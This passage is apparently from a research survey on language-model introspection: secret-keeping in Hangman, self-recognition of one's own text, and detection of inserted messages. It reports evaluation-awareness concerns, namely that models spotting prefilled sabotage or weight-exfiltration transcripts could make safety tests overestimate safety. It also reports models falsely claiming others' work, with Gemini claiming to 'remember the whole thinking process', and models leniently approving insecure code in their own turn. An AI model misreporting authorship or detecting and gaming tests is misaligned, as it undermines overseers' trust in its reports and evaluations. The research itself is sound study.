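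Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned the argument about hidden choices into a theorem. In Hangman, the host picks a word and the player guesses its letters. Let $H$ be the visible conversation so far and $x$ the player's next message. A system that works only from the visible conversation draws its reply $y$ from a distribution that depends on nothing else:

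$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H, x)$$

Suppose the board shows a four-letter word with only the second letter, "a", filled in, and both "jazz" and "cart" fit all the guesses so far. The player guesses "z". If the word is "jazz", the host must fill in two letters, and if it is "cart", none. The system's distribution over replies is the same in both games, so it can't be reliably correct in both. Random sampling doesn't help, and neither does the cache, because its contents are also the same in both games.

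The proof assumes that the secret can differ between two games with the same transcript. It doesn't apply to a host who always chooses "jazz", who could answer every guess correctly without storing anything between turns. Models can hold secrets of this kind. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it, and to deny the word even when a user guesses it. Training put the secret into the weights, so the model can recompute it in any conversation, and its consistency is not evidence that it remembers choosing a word.

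Baldelli and colleagues then tested four openly available models as Hangman hosts. After four turns they split the conversation into several copies. In one they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was one of five candidates that fitted the board. A model passed if it said "yes" to the word it had revealed and "no" to the other four. The table gives the percentage of 50 games in which each model passed, first with only the visible conversation, then with all its earlier private reasoning kept in the context, then with a short private note that it rewrote at every turn.

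| Model | Visible conversation only | Private reasoning kept | Private note kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

Four commercial or research memory systems, which save and retrieve material from the visible conversation, scored between 0% and 14%. They couldn't have saved the word, because it had never appeared in the conversation.

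The failures varied by model. GPT-OSS 20B typically denied every candidate word, while the larger GPT-OSS 120B often agreed to several in the same game. The team ran the same test with a model playing a patient whose illness a medical student has to diagnose. With only the visible conversation, models scored between 2% and 26%. Keeping the reasoning helped three of the models but hardly helped Qwen3 32B, which tended to reveal the illness. A student practising with such a patient could get answers that fit no single illness and have no way to notice.

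The high scores in the last two columns show that a few words of private text are enough for a model to name the word. They don't show access to earlier activations, since another model given the same text could also have named it. A user who can't see the private text may easily mistake the model's answer for memory of an unspoken thought.

All of these tests call for a choice that doesn't affect the visible reply. When a model is about to write "DONE", it predicts "DONE", and nothing in the task makes it also choose a number. A model that fails to hold a secret number could still plan a reply before writing its first word. Researchers test for such planning by swapping stored states.

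### Slips that come from sampling

Sampling can also put a word into the transcript that the model gave a lower probability than another. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* measured how often this happens with simple factual questions. The models read an equipment log with, say, seven warnings, then answered whether it listed more than five. The researcher recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before the software sampled one.

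Most samplers discard unlikely tokens before drawing, so in most cases the false answer could not appear. It remained possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, and false answers appeared even where the model preferred the true one. The figure depends heavily on the sampler's settings, since a stricter cut-off would have produced no such slips from the same probabilities.

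If a model writes "no" in this way and a user asks whether it meant that, the model could reach "sorry, I meant yes" by retrieving its earlier preference, by recomputing it, or by checking the reply against the log, as a person could. Most corrections that users see could also arise in any of these ways, because a slip usually stands out by being false, badly phrased or out of place, which is visible in the text.

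A correction would be stronger evidence of access to earlier internal states if the transcript gave no hint of which word the model had favoured. Picking a secret number comes close to meeting this condition. If the software draws "3" from a model that had leaned towards "7", nothing in the conversation makes "3" look wrong. In the same paper, the researcher let sampling pick a number, left it in the conversation, and then asked the models for their choice. Their later preference matched the sampled number about 99% of the time. Reading the text is enough to explain this result, and repeating the written number was also sensible, since it was the only choice the model had made. The researcher didn't ask whether another number had been likelier, which could have revealed a stored preference.

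### Which reasoning stays in the context

Reasoning models write private reasoning before each reply, and it often contains the real grounds for that reply. Whether a model can read this reasoning on the next turn depends on the surrounding software. In 2025, Anthropic's developer interface normally removed reasoning from past turns, so it was no longer available to the model, which saved room for the conversation itself, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*. The reasoning stayed while the model was calling a program and waiting for its output, and the developer or the interface could drop it once that cycle was complete. Baldelli and colleagues cite OpenAI documentation for the same practice of discarding reasoning between turns.

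According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the interface now keeps earlier reasoning by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. It still strips reasoning by default for older models. Developers can override either default. A Claude model's ability to say why it wrote something two turns ago may therefore change with its version or a developer's setting, even if its capacity for introspection stays the same.

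Removing the reasoning also removes any traces it left in the activations of the visible reply, because the model recomputes those activations from the shortened conversation. A model that picks the Hangman word "jazz" in its reasoning and writes only a row of blanks loses the word. On the next turn, it has no more information about the word than an outside reader who sees the same blanks. Baldelli and colleagues document this failure in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

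The same holds for explanations. If a user asks why the model recommended one medicine over another, and the interface has dropped the reasoning, the model can only work from the recommendation and the rest of the visible conversation. It may work out the same reasons again. But if the original reasoning depended on a chance result of sampling, such as an early misreading that the reply never mentioned, the model cannot find that misreading in the text that remains.

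If a model's earlier reasoning is still in its context, the model could explain a reply correctly by reading that reasoning. Researchers who ask a model about its earlier replies therefore need to report whether the reasoning was kept. If it was, the model might also detect an inserted reply because it doesn't match the reasoning. Experiments that alter the reasoning itself also raise the question of whether the model notices the change.

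Developers also decide which kinds of inserted text researchers can test. Anthropic refuses prefilled openings for its recent Claude models and has introduced a change meant to hinder distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. According to its help page, software that rewrites earlier turns in the middle of a conversation may need adjustment, for example if it compresses the history, inserts system reminders or changes the available tools. Researchers also rewrite earlier turns when they edit a model's past messages, so the change may affect their experiments too. Openly available models have no such restrictions, since a researcher who runs one controls every token in its context and every entry in its cache.

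## Recognising one's own writing among other texts

Self-recognition tests reverse the setup of the guessing games, in which the model's supposed choice never appeared in the conversation. An experimenter shows a model finished texts, at least one of which it wrote in an earlier session, and asks which are its own. The model can see the whole output but nothing else from the time of writing.

### The first studies

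Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets that included human-written summaries. In the pairwise test, a model had to identify which of two summaries of an article was its own, with the other written by another model or a person. Because models often favour an option for its position, the team asked each question in both orders and averaged the model's confidence. Swapping the order changed Llama 2's choice 89% of the time and GPT-4's 25% of the time.

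In the pairwise test, GPT-4 told its own summaries from those by people and other models with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also beat 50%, but Llama 2 could tell its summaries from those by people and not from those by the GPT models. In the individual test, a model saw one summary and answered yes or no to whether it had written it. Only GPT-4 could distinguish authors to any useful degree, and it very rarely said yes, even to its own summaries. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy in the pairwise test. The fine-tuned models that recognised their own summaries best also preferred them most strongly when asked to judge quality, which is a problem for developers who use models to grade other models.

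Laine and colleagues included self-recognition in their Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. The model continues the opening of a human-written text, and the test pairs its continuation with the original. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which adapts these tasks, describes two forms. In the "who" form, the model says which of two unnamed writers it is. In the "groups" form, it sees one text by each writer and then matches a new pair of texts to the writers. A model could pass the "groups" form just by noticing that two texts share a style, without recognising either writer as itself. Lindsey describes Laine's results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance.

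Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found no consistent self-recognition in ten models. They modelled their test on the security questions banks ask. Each model wrote questions whose answers should help it recognise itself, such as a request to invent an entity with three unique powers. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each then had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

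Some models scored above chance and others well below it. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked the models which answer they preferred. They conclude that the models were picking what they took to be the best answer, whoever wrote it. Guessing would have given a score of 50%, so GPT-3.5 could tell the two answers apart but usually picked the wrong one as its own.

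Accuracy exceeded 90% on a few questions, where the answers often had a distinctive preamble, refusal or layout. Models did no better on questions they had written themselves, so they apparently couldn't predict which questions would make their own answers recognisable.

### Quality, length and reluctance

Later work has mostly attributed the disagreement to differences in how researchers asked the question. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on texts of about 100 and 500 words. Each model had written a tenth of the texts. A model that always answered "no" when asked whether it had written a text would score 90%, but the models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. When they had to name the author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, which is about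 chance. They named GPT or Claude models in 94% of their guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

Some failures came from caution. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Such a "no" reveals little about whether the model noticed anything in the text.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 21 models on summaries, general conversation, safety questions and code. Models did better with two texts to compare than with one, and their performance varied a great deal between kinds of task. The team also repeated Davidson's check by asking which of two texts was better instead of which was the model's own. The two judgments were closely correlated ($R^2$ between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the task). The team measured general quality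 with ratings from Arena, a website where people vote between models' replies. Models scored almost perfectly against much lower-rated models and below chance against higher-rated ones.

St. Amand and colleagues then estimated how well each model would do against an opponent with the same rating. In pairs, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above 50%, with an average of about 60%. For single texts, the average was 54%. So quality doesn't fully explain these results. But an equal rating doesn't make two particular texts equally good, and the team didn't control for length or correctness.

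Length may account for much of the remaining ability to recognise one's own writing, at least in code. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, could recognise their own solutions to Python problems. When judging single solutions, the models scored between 49% and 58% on the average of two rates, how often they accepted their own code and how often they rejected other code. Always answering "no" would score 50%. In pairs, a model's accuracy depended almost entirely on whether its own solution tended to be the longer one (a correlation of 0.93 across 14 pairings). GPT-5 picked its own code over Grok 4 Fast's 81.9% of the time, but always choosing the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the shortest code of the four models in the full comparison, scored between 29% and 31% against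 every opponent.

Barkhordar and Thapa next removed comments and type annotations from the code, renamed its local variables and standardised its layout. Ten of twelve repeated tests gave results between 44% and 58%, none reliably different from chance. A simple classifier trained on the code could still distinguish most of the pairs, so the code still contained evidence of authorship that the models didn't use. An early version of one prompt listed the candidate authors in the same order as their solutions, and most models scored 86% to 99% from the order alone.

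### The perplexity account

When a model does recognise its text, one candidate cue is how predictable the text is. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $S_t$ is the surprise of token $t$. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model. A model could in principle claim whatever it finds easy to predict. It would need no memory of writing the text and no description of its own style.

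Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models prefer their own text because they prefer predictable text. They gave eight models pairs of replies from Arena and compared the models' verdicts with people's votes. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other reply. In a test of six openly available models, four favoured the more predictable reply, the one with lower perplexity, more strongly than people did. In those four, it made little difference whether the model had written that reply itself.

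The models in the experiment were asked to choose the better reply and were never asked who wrote it. The experiment also left out GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because its probabilities weren't available.

Predictability also depends on what comes before the text. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four small models summarise BBC articles in one or two sentences, then used perplexity to try to tell these summaries from the BBC's own. They reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary by the model looks more like the model's work than a randomly chosen summary by a person. Guessing gives 50%. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity gave 99.2% with the article in the context and 47.9% without it. Without the article, Ministral 3 8B's gave 32.3%, which means the BBC's summaries tended to be more predictable to the model than its own.

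A classifier that used the models' activations instead reached at least 98.6% even without the article. A model's activations while reading a summary therefore contain more evidence about the summary's origin than perplexity does. The researchers trained the classifier on labelled examples, so this doesn't show that a model uses that evidence when answering a question. The classifier also only had to distinguish model-written summaries from human-written ones, not one model's summaries from another's. Asvin G. and Lindsey report a related sign of familiarity, lower entropy when a model reads its own text than when it reads another model's.

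### A direction that shifts authorship claims

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, studied the internals of a model that could recognise its own writing. They compared the chat version of Llama 3 8B with the base version, which hadn't had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When shown single texts from four collections, the chat version correctly distinguished its own writing from people's 52.3% to 65.8% of the time, and three of the four results were clearly above chance. The base version scored about 50% on all four. When shown pairs of texts, the chat version could still tell its own from a person's after the researchers trimmed all texts to equal length, but it largely lost the ability to tell its own from other models'.

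To find where the judgment forms, the team took 290 pairs on which the chat model had answered correctly for both texts. They recorded its activations just before each answer and subtracted the average for human-written texts from the average for the model's own, which gave a vector in the residual stream. Adding this vector at around layer 16 made the model claim to have written nearly every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing nearly every one. Asked who had written a news report about election lawsuits, the model normally suggested a journalist, but with the vector added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

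Adding a vector can force behaviour that a model would never normally produce, so the team also removed the direction. Authorship claims fell from about 50% to under 30%, while answers to unrelated questions didn't change. The team then added the vector only to the tokens of a text the model was reading, not at the answer position. The model became more likely to claim that text, and when it chose between two texts, the vector could change its choice. The direction therefore affects how the model processes a text as well as what it answers.

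These results seem to contradict the perplexity account, under which the model's claims of authorship should follow predictability. In the continuation task, the chat model's own text was more predictable than the person's in 99% of pairs, yet its confidence barely correlated with the difference (−0.04). Across all comparisons the correlation never exceeded 0.16. The model would usually have done better by relying on perplexity alone. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that it learned what its own output is like during its training as an assistant, which would also explain why the base version failed.

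The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they tested different things. A model could favour predictable replies when it grades quality but use other cues when it judges authorship. A direction also shows where in the model an answer forms but not what evidence it is based on, so predictability could still be a minor input.

The direction may also represent something broader than "self", such as "this sounds like an assistant". The texts that activated it most strongly were cheerful and conversational, as many chat models are, and those at the opposite end were unpleasant or technical. The team built the vector from contrasts with human writing, and the model could barely tell its own text from that of other chat models once length was equal. The detailed evidence also comes from one small model.

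### Why a fresh session says little about earlier states

In all these tests, the model reads the text in a new context, without the cache from the writing session. If the prompt includes the original article, the model can form some estimate of what it would have written, but it can't retrieve the state that preceded the first word of the summary. It can judge only by the text's style and predictability. *AwarenessBench* therefore calls the task "amnesic authorship attribution" and contrasts it with human recognition, which may draw on memory of an event. For the same reason, a model that fails the task may still be able to use its earlier states within a single conversation.

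Text can still carry information about the writer's earlier internal state. Ardoin and colleagues added a different random vector to the activations of each of two copies of the same model while it wrote. They then ran the finished texts through the model and trained a classifier on the resulting activations to identify which copy had written each text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 99.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The classifier recovered information about the writer's internal state, but it did so through the text. A model that learned about its earlier state this way and reported it would fail Lindsey's internality condition.

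A model can also be trained to claim another model's style as its own, so its claim to have written a text may be false. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen 3.0 30B's writing, and it continued to do so in test formats it had not been trained on. Fine-tuning also moved Qwen's answers up by an average of 1.14 places when the model judged other models' answers.

### The assistant's turn as a cue

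An experimenter can restore some of the missing history by placing the text in the assistant's turn, after everything that preceded it in the original session, so that the model recomputes its forecast. St. Amand and colleagues tested both this layout and the usual one, which puts the candidate texts in a user's message. The table gives their estimates of accuracy against an opponent of equal rating.

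| Model | Pair, in user's message | Pair, in assistant's turns | Single text, in user's message | Single text, in assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 79.2% | 61.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.2% | 69.1% | 52.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 52.4% | 60.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 71.9% | 51.4% | 51.7% |

If a model could compare a reply with its recomputed prediction, it should have recognised its own writing better when the text was placed in the assistant's turn. The two Claude models did improve when judging pairs of texts, but no model improved appreciably on single texts, and Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 did worse. One possible reason is that any text in the assistant's turn looks like the model's own work, whoever wrote it.

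In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes, without asking who wrote them. The same code appeared either in a user's message in a new conversation or as the assistant's previous reply, with the user asking for a rating in the next message. Models often rated the code as safer and more correct when it was in their own turn, and in one setting this made them five times as likely to approve insecure code.

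The leniency applied mostly to bad work. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, its ratings separated working from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in one reply. Stating in the prompt that the model had written the code had much less influence than the code's position in the conversation, typically changing ratings by less than half a point on a ten-point scale.

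The bias shrank or disappeared in most cases when the code in the assistant's turn came from another model, so position alone was usually not enough to explain it. Claude Sonnet 4, rating GPT-5's code in the same layouts, kept an AUROC of 0.99. Some bias remained for risky computer actions that none of the tested models had produced. Khullar and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that models recognise their own answers in some way.

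The experiment does not show how models recognise their own code. A model might find the code predictable after the request, or compare it with a recomputed forecast of what it would write. Style could also explain the result, since a model may not accept code in a foreign style as its own even when it appears in the right place. Experiments that insert a message into a conversation have the same problem, because a change of style can reveal the insertion.

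## Asking frontier models whether their earlier messages were inserted

When someone inserts a reply into a conversation, the model can still recompute or retrieve its prediction of what it would have said. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell such insertions from their own words, an ability they call prefill awareness. The team includes researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

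The team worried mainly about the effect on safety tests. To see whether a model would sabotage its developer's research, testers may give it a record in which it seems to have already started, then check whether it continues. A model that recognises it never took those actions might stop for that reason alone, and testers would then overestimate how safe it is.

### Planted opinions on trivial choices

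Harmful insertions are a poor test of whether a model knows a message was inserted, because a model that won't continue a speech about taking over the world may have noticed only that the speech is harmful. Wang and colleagues therefore used questions where nothing is at stake, such as "Tea or coffee?". GPT-5 wrote 3,000 of them, avoiding politics, ethics, AI safety and anything with a correct answer, and 1,527 remained after the team removed duplicates.

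The team asked a model each question in seven wordings that pressed it to choose, and kept only the questions on which it picked the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had 652 such preferences, compared with about 24 expected from random choice. For example, Opus 4.5 preferred indie games to blockbusters, so a reply praising blockbusters was unlikely to be its own.

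The insertions took three forms. The first was the start of a train of thought that leaned towards an option and broke off mid-sentence. For commercial models that don't accept text in their private reasoning, the team put this in the visible reply, in a block labelled as thinking. The second was about the first 25 words of the reply itself, which also broke off. The third was a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer.

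Some inserted texts supported the model's usual choice and others opposed it. In the main experiment, the tested model had written the inserted text itself in a separate session, where it was told to argue for a given option. The team dropped any text if Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, couldn't identify which option the text favored.

The researchers recorded two outcomes, resistance and detection. A model resisted if its final answer departed from the inserted position, as judged by GPT-5. To measure detection, the researchers followed up by telling the model that someone might have tampered with its earlier messages and asking it to answer "me" if it had written everything or "not me" if it hadn't. The model had to answer immediately, with its reasoning turned off.

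When the insertion opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for about 35% of the thoughts, 35% of the openings and 9% of the complete replies. It never gave that answer about conversations with no insertion. The paper combines the two rates into balanced accuracy, the average of the share of insertions a model catches and the share of untouched conversations it clears:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.352 + 1.000) = 0.676$$

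The paper reports a score of 67.6% for inserted thoughts, although the model missed nearly two in three of them. A model that always answered "me" would score 50%, and the 9% detection rate for complete replies gives a score of only about 55%.

Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms in this experiment, so it was right whenever it said a thought was not its own. Its claims of authorship were weak evidence, though, because it missed many insertions. If half the conversations contained an inserted thought, only about 61% of those it claimed as its own would contain none.

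Other models behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of opposing thoughts and 66% of opposing openings, with false-positive rates of 4% or less. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 hardly ever answered "not me". Their results aren't strictly comparable, because each model was tested on its own set of stable preferences. All eight models came from the minority whose services let outsiders write part of a reply.

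A model's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked Opus 4.5 whether it had written every word of its previous turns, without mentioning tampering, its accuracy fell in every condition. When they let it reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on opposing thoughts reached 96%, against 72% for the standard question in that comparison. With the most effective prompting, it detected about 95% of inserted thoughts. Indiscriminate suspicion can't explain these results, because a balanced accuracy of 96% means a false-positive rate of at most 8%. On complete replies, where its accuracy was near chance with the standard question, reasoning or a list of warning signs raised it to around 70%.

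### Flagging an insertion and departing from it

Detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08 between balanced detection accuracy and the resistance rate across all models and conditions. With inserted openings, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but still followed it in 28% of trials, and departed from it without flagging it in 12%. With complete replies, it flagged the text but still followed it in 4% of trials, and departed from it without flagging it in 28%.

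Opus 4.5 could resist inserted text quite smoothly. One inserted opening praised colour-coded folders for engaging the brain in ways that text labels "simply", and broke off there. The model finished the sentence with "cannot match" and went on, "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels". When the inserted text was a complete reply, the model more often gave its usual answer without commenting on the earlier one. The user had asked a new question, so the model could answer without remembering its first intention.

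To find out what drives each outcome, the team had four other models rewrite the insertions in their own styles while keeping the arguments. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{opposing} + \beta_2\,\text{restyled} + \beta_3\,(\text{opposing}\times\text{restyled}) + \beta_4\,\text{form}$$

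Here $P$ is the probability of detection or of resistance, "opposing" is 1 if the text argued against the model's preference, "restyled" is 1 if another model had rewritten it, and "form" stands for the type of insertion. Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 4.73 would raise a detection rate of 20% to 54%. The table gives the ratios for the four models that detected insertions above chance.

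| Model | Detection, opposing text | Detection, restyled text | Resistance, opposing text | Resistance, restyled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.74 | 4.73 | 32.4 | 1.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.77 | 5.73 | 16.8 | 1.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.72 | 22.7 | 6.54 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.72 | 0.99 | 13.5 | 0.61 |

For the three Claude models, style mattered most for detection and preference mattered most for resistance. Style didn't affect Gemini 3 Flash's answers about authorship. The apparent effect of style on Opus 4.5's resistance mostly disappeared when the team accounted for some questions being easier to resist than others.

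Two further experiments support this division. In the first, the tested model wrote the insertions, with five of its own ordinary replies to imitate. Opus 4.5's detection rates fell to 6% for thoughts and to zero for openings and complete replies, and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 89% to 4% for thoughts. Resistance fell too, but by less. In the second, the team went back to the questions on which Opus 4.5's preferences had been less consistent. It resisted opposing insertions more often when its preference was more consistent, but its detection rate stayed about the same.

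The gap between the two measures widened on serious subjects. The team assembled 331 questions about ethics and about statements such as "Increasing my power is the highest priority for me". On these, Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted thoughts rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. Almost none of its replies disowned the inserted text. In one case, a planted reply condemned the user for waking a niece for school. Opus 4.5 reversed the verdict but treated the planted reply as its own, saying its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

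A model that answers "me" may not have considered the question. The team had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite insertions in pirate dialect, in capitals with many exclamation marks, and in a cute internet style with stutters and swapped letters. All three styles would look odd to a human reader. Sonnet 4.5 identified nearly all of these insertions as not its own. DeepSeek V3 answered "me" for all 2,076 insertions in pirate dialect and all of those in capitals. Gemma 3 27B identified 1% of the insertions in capitals and 96% of those in the cute style as not its own. The team cautions that such extreme text might draw a model into role-play, where its usual behaviour no longer applies.

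### The reasons Opus 4.5 gave

Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort the reasons Opus 4.5 gave in 2,322 cases where it had concluded that its text was tampered with. For inserted thoughts, 97% of the explanations mentioned an odd structure, above all the visible thinking block, which Opus 4.5 rarely produces in reply to casual questions. For openings, 77% mentioned an unfamiliar voice and 57% mentioned claims that an AI would not make. For example, Opus 4.5 rejected a stated preference for chewy gummies, saying that it has no taste experiences. For complete replies, 69% mentioned an unfamiliar voice and 50% mentioned a contradiction between the earlier reply and the later one.

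A careful outside reader could use any of these clues, but the model may not have relied on them when it answered without reasoning. The untampered replies that the paper prints for the thinking condition also begin with a visible thinking block. If the other untampered replies did too, the block couldn't have distinguished the two groups, and Opus 4.5 must have used something else.

The contradictions raise a different problem because the model creates them by resisting the insertion. When an inserted thought leaned towards saltwater and Opus 4.5 then wrote "Freshwater", the transcript contained a mismatch that the model could point to later. This could explain, from the text alone, why opposing insertions were somewhat easier to detect than agreeing ones. An outside reader who didn't know which option Opus 4.5 preferred could still have noticed that the reply changed direction.

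### Agents that disown their own history

The same team tried longer records of AI agents at work, which are closer to what safety testers use. They took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying a model's weights out of a company or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript off shortly before another harmful step, presented it to a model as the model's own history, and let the model write the next message. Then they asked the model whether the earlier messages were its own. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

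This result may not show strong awareness, because the test has no control. The team couldn't collect transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really behaved this badly, so nobody knows how often it would deny its own misconduct. A model that denied any serious wrongdoing, whoever had committed it, would score just as well.

For harmless work, a model's own transcripts can serve as a control. Six models worked through 50 programming tasks, and each also produced simulated agent sessions and ordinary chats with another model playing the user. The models then judged their own and others' transcripts, with four versions of the question. The table gives balanced accuracy for the programming tasks and chats, first with a short question and then with one that explained prefilling and listed signs to look for. For Claude models, the team left out transcripts by other Claude models.

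| Model | Programming, short question | Programming, detailed question | Chats, short question | Chats, detailed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 76.7% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 86.3% | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% | 67.0% | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 58.2% | 74.0% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 46.2% | 49.5% | 50.0% |

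The best model for one kind of transcript was near chance on another, and rewording the question changed Opus 4.6's score by 32 points. If a model had a general ability to recognise its own messages, it should show up across these columns. The chats are also an imperfect test because the simulated user adapted to what the assistant said, so a model could pick up on differences in the user's half of the conversation.

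GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim programming transcripts in which the agent had solved the problem, so they seem to have confused authorship with credit. When shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely claimed to have written the messages and to "remember the whole thinking process". Opus 4.6 did the opposite on this question and denied writing most of its own successful work, as well as that of other models.

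Another cue came from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Inspect attached an identifier to GPT-5.2's messages when it saved them. When it later sent those messages to another model, it could add the identifier to the end of the text as a string of code between two tags. The researchers didn't see the tags in Inspect's transcript viewer, but the tested model received them. Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that the messages weren't its own, saying that it would not put hidden tracking data into its replies. On chats, leaving the tags in changed its rate of attribution by 24 percentage points. On programming transcripts, the rate moved 8.5 points in the other direction, though there were only 47 transcripts.

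The tags did show that something had happened to the messages, so Opus 4.5 was right to be suspicious. But researchers who found high accuracy without knowing about the tags could easily have concluded that the model recognised its own work. Wang and colleagues advise testers to check the raw requests sent to the model, not just the transcript on their screen.

### Replaced turns in other people's conversations

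Differences between transcripts in the agent tests make it hard to compare models. The team's last experiment gave 14 models the same 2,772 items, made up of 14 versions of each of 198 conversations from two public collections. Some versions left the conversation unchanged. The others replaced one assistant message with text from another source, usually one of six language models. Some of the replacement text was paraphrased or written by one model imitating another's style.

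Each model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the marked message came from a different source than the other assistant messages. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, here the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen replaced message as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original. Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.80. The other recent Claude models scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.66. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini scored between 0.34 and 0.43, so they tended to rate the originals as more suspicious than the replacements.

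The model under test hadn't written the original messages, so it had to notice that one message didn't match its neighbours, not recognise its own words. In one conversation about crime near an address in Richmond, Virginia, the assistant's messages were short and casual until a long, formal list of resources from GPT-4o mini appeared. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the list an 85, citing the change of style, while GPT-4o mini, which had written it, gave it a 10. For each tested model, which of the six had written the replacement made little difference. This fits a general sensitivity to mismatch better than familiarity with any particular writer.

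The models almost never mentioned tampering unless they were asked about it. The team replayed the conversations as the model's own history, ended each with a request to continue, and collected 38,808 continuations. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned tampering, each in fewer than 1% of its continuations. In one case, a conversation about a person who denied the Holocaust contained an assistant message about the software LangChain. When asked, Sonnet 4 rated the chance that someone had inserted the message at 100. When told only to continue, it ignored the message and went on advising the user about the hurtful remarks.

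That reply was sensible because the user had asked for help, not an audit. But it means a researcher can't conclude that a model missed an insertion just because it didn't comment on it. A model's answer to a direct question also doesn't show that it had noticed anything before being asked, because it might have examined the transcript only then.

### Whether these answers draw on earlier states

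The models could have based everything they reported on the text. Wang and colleagues say that their experiments are behavioural and don't identify the mechanism. They also didn't run the outside-reader test, in which a second model judges the preference transcripts, so the 35% detection rate doesn't even show that Opus 4.5 had an advantage over another model.

The stable preferences should show whether a model judges by predicting what it would have said, since someone unfamiliar with the model can't easily guess that Opus 4.5 prefers origami to knitting.

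The results offer only weak evidence that Opus 4.5 compared inserted answers with the answer it was about to give. If it had, its detection rate should have risen with the strength of its preference, but the rate stayed flat. Detection almost disappeared once the insertions imitated its ordinary replies, even though they still argued for the option it had always rejected.

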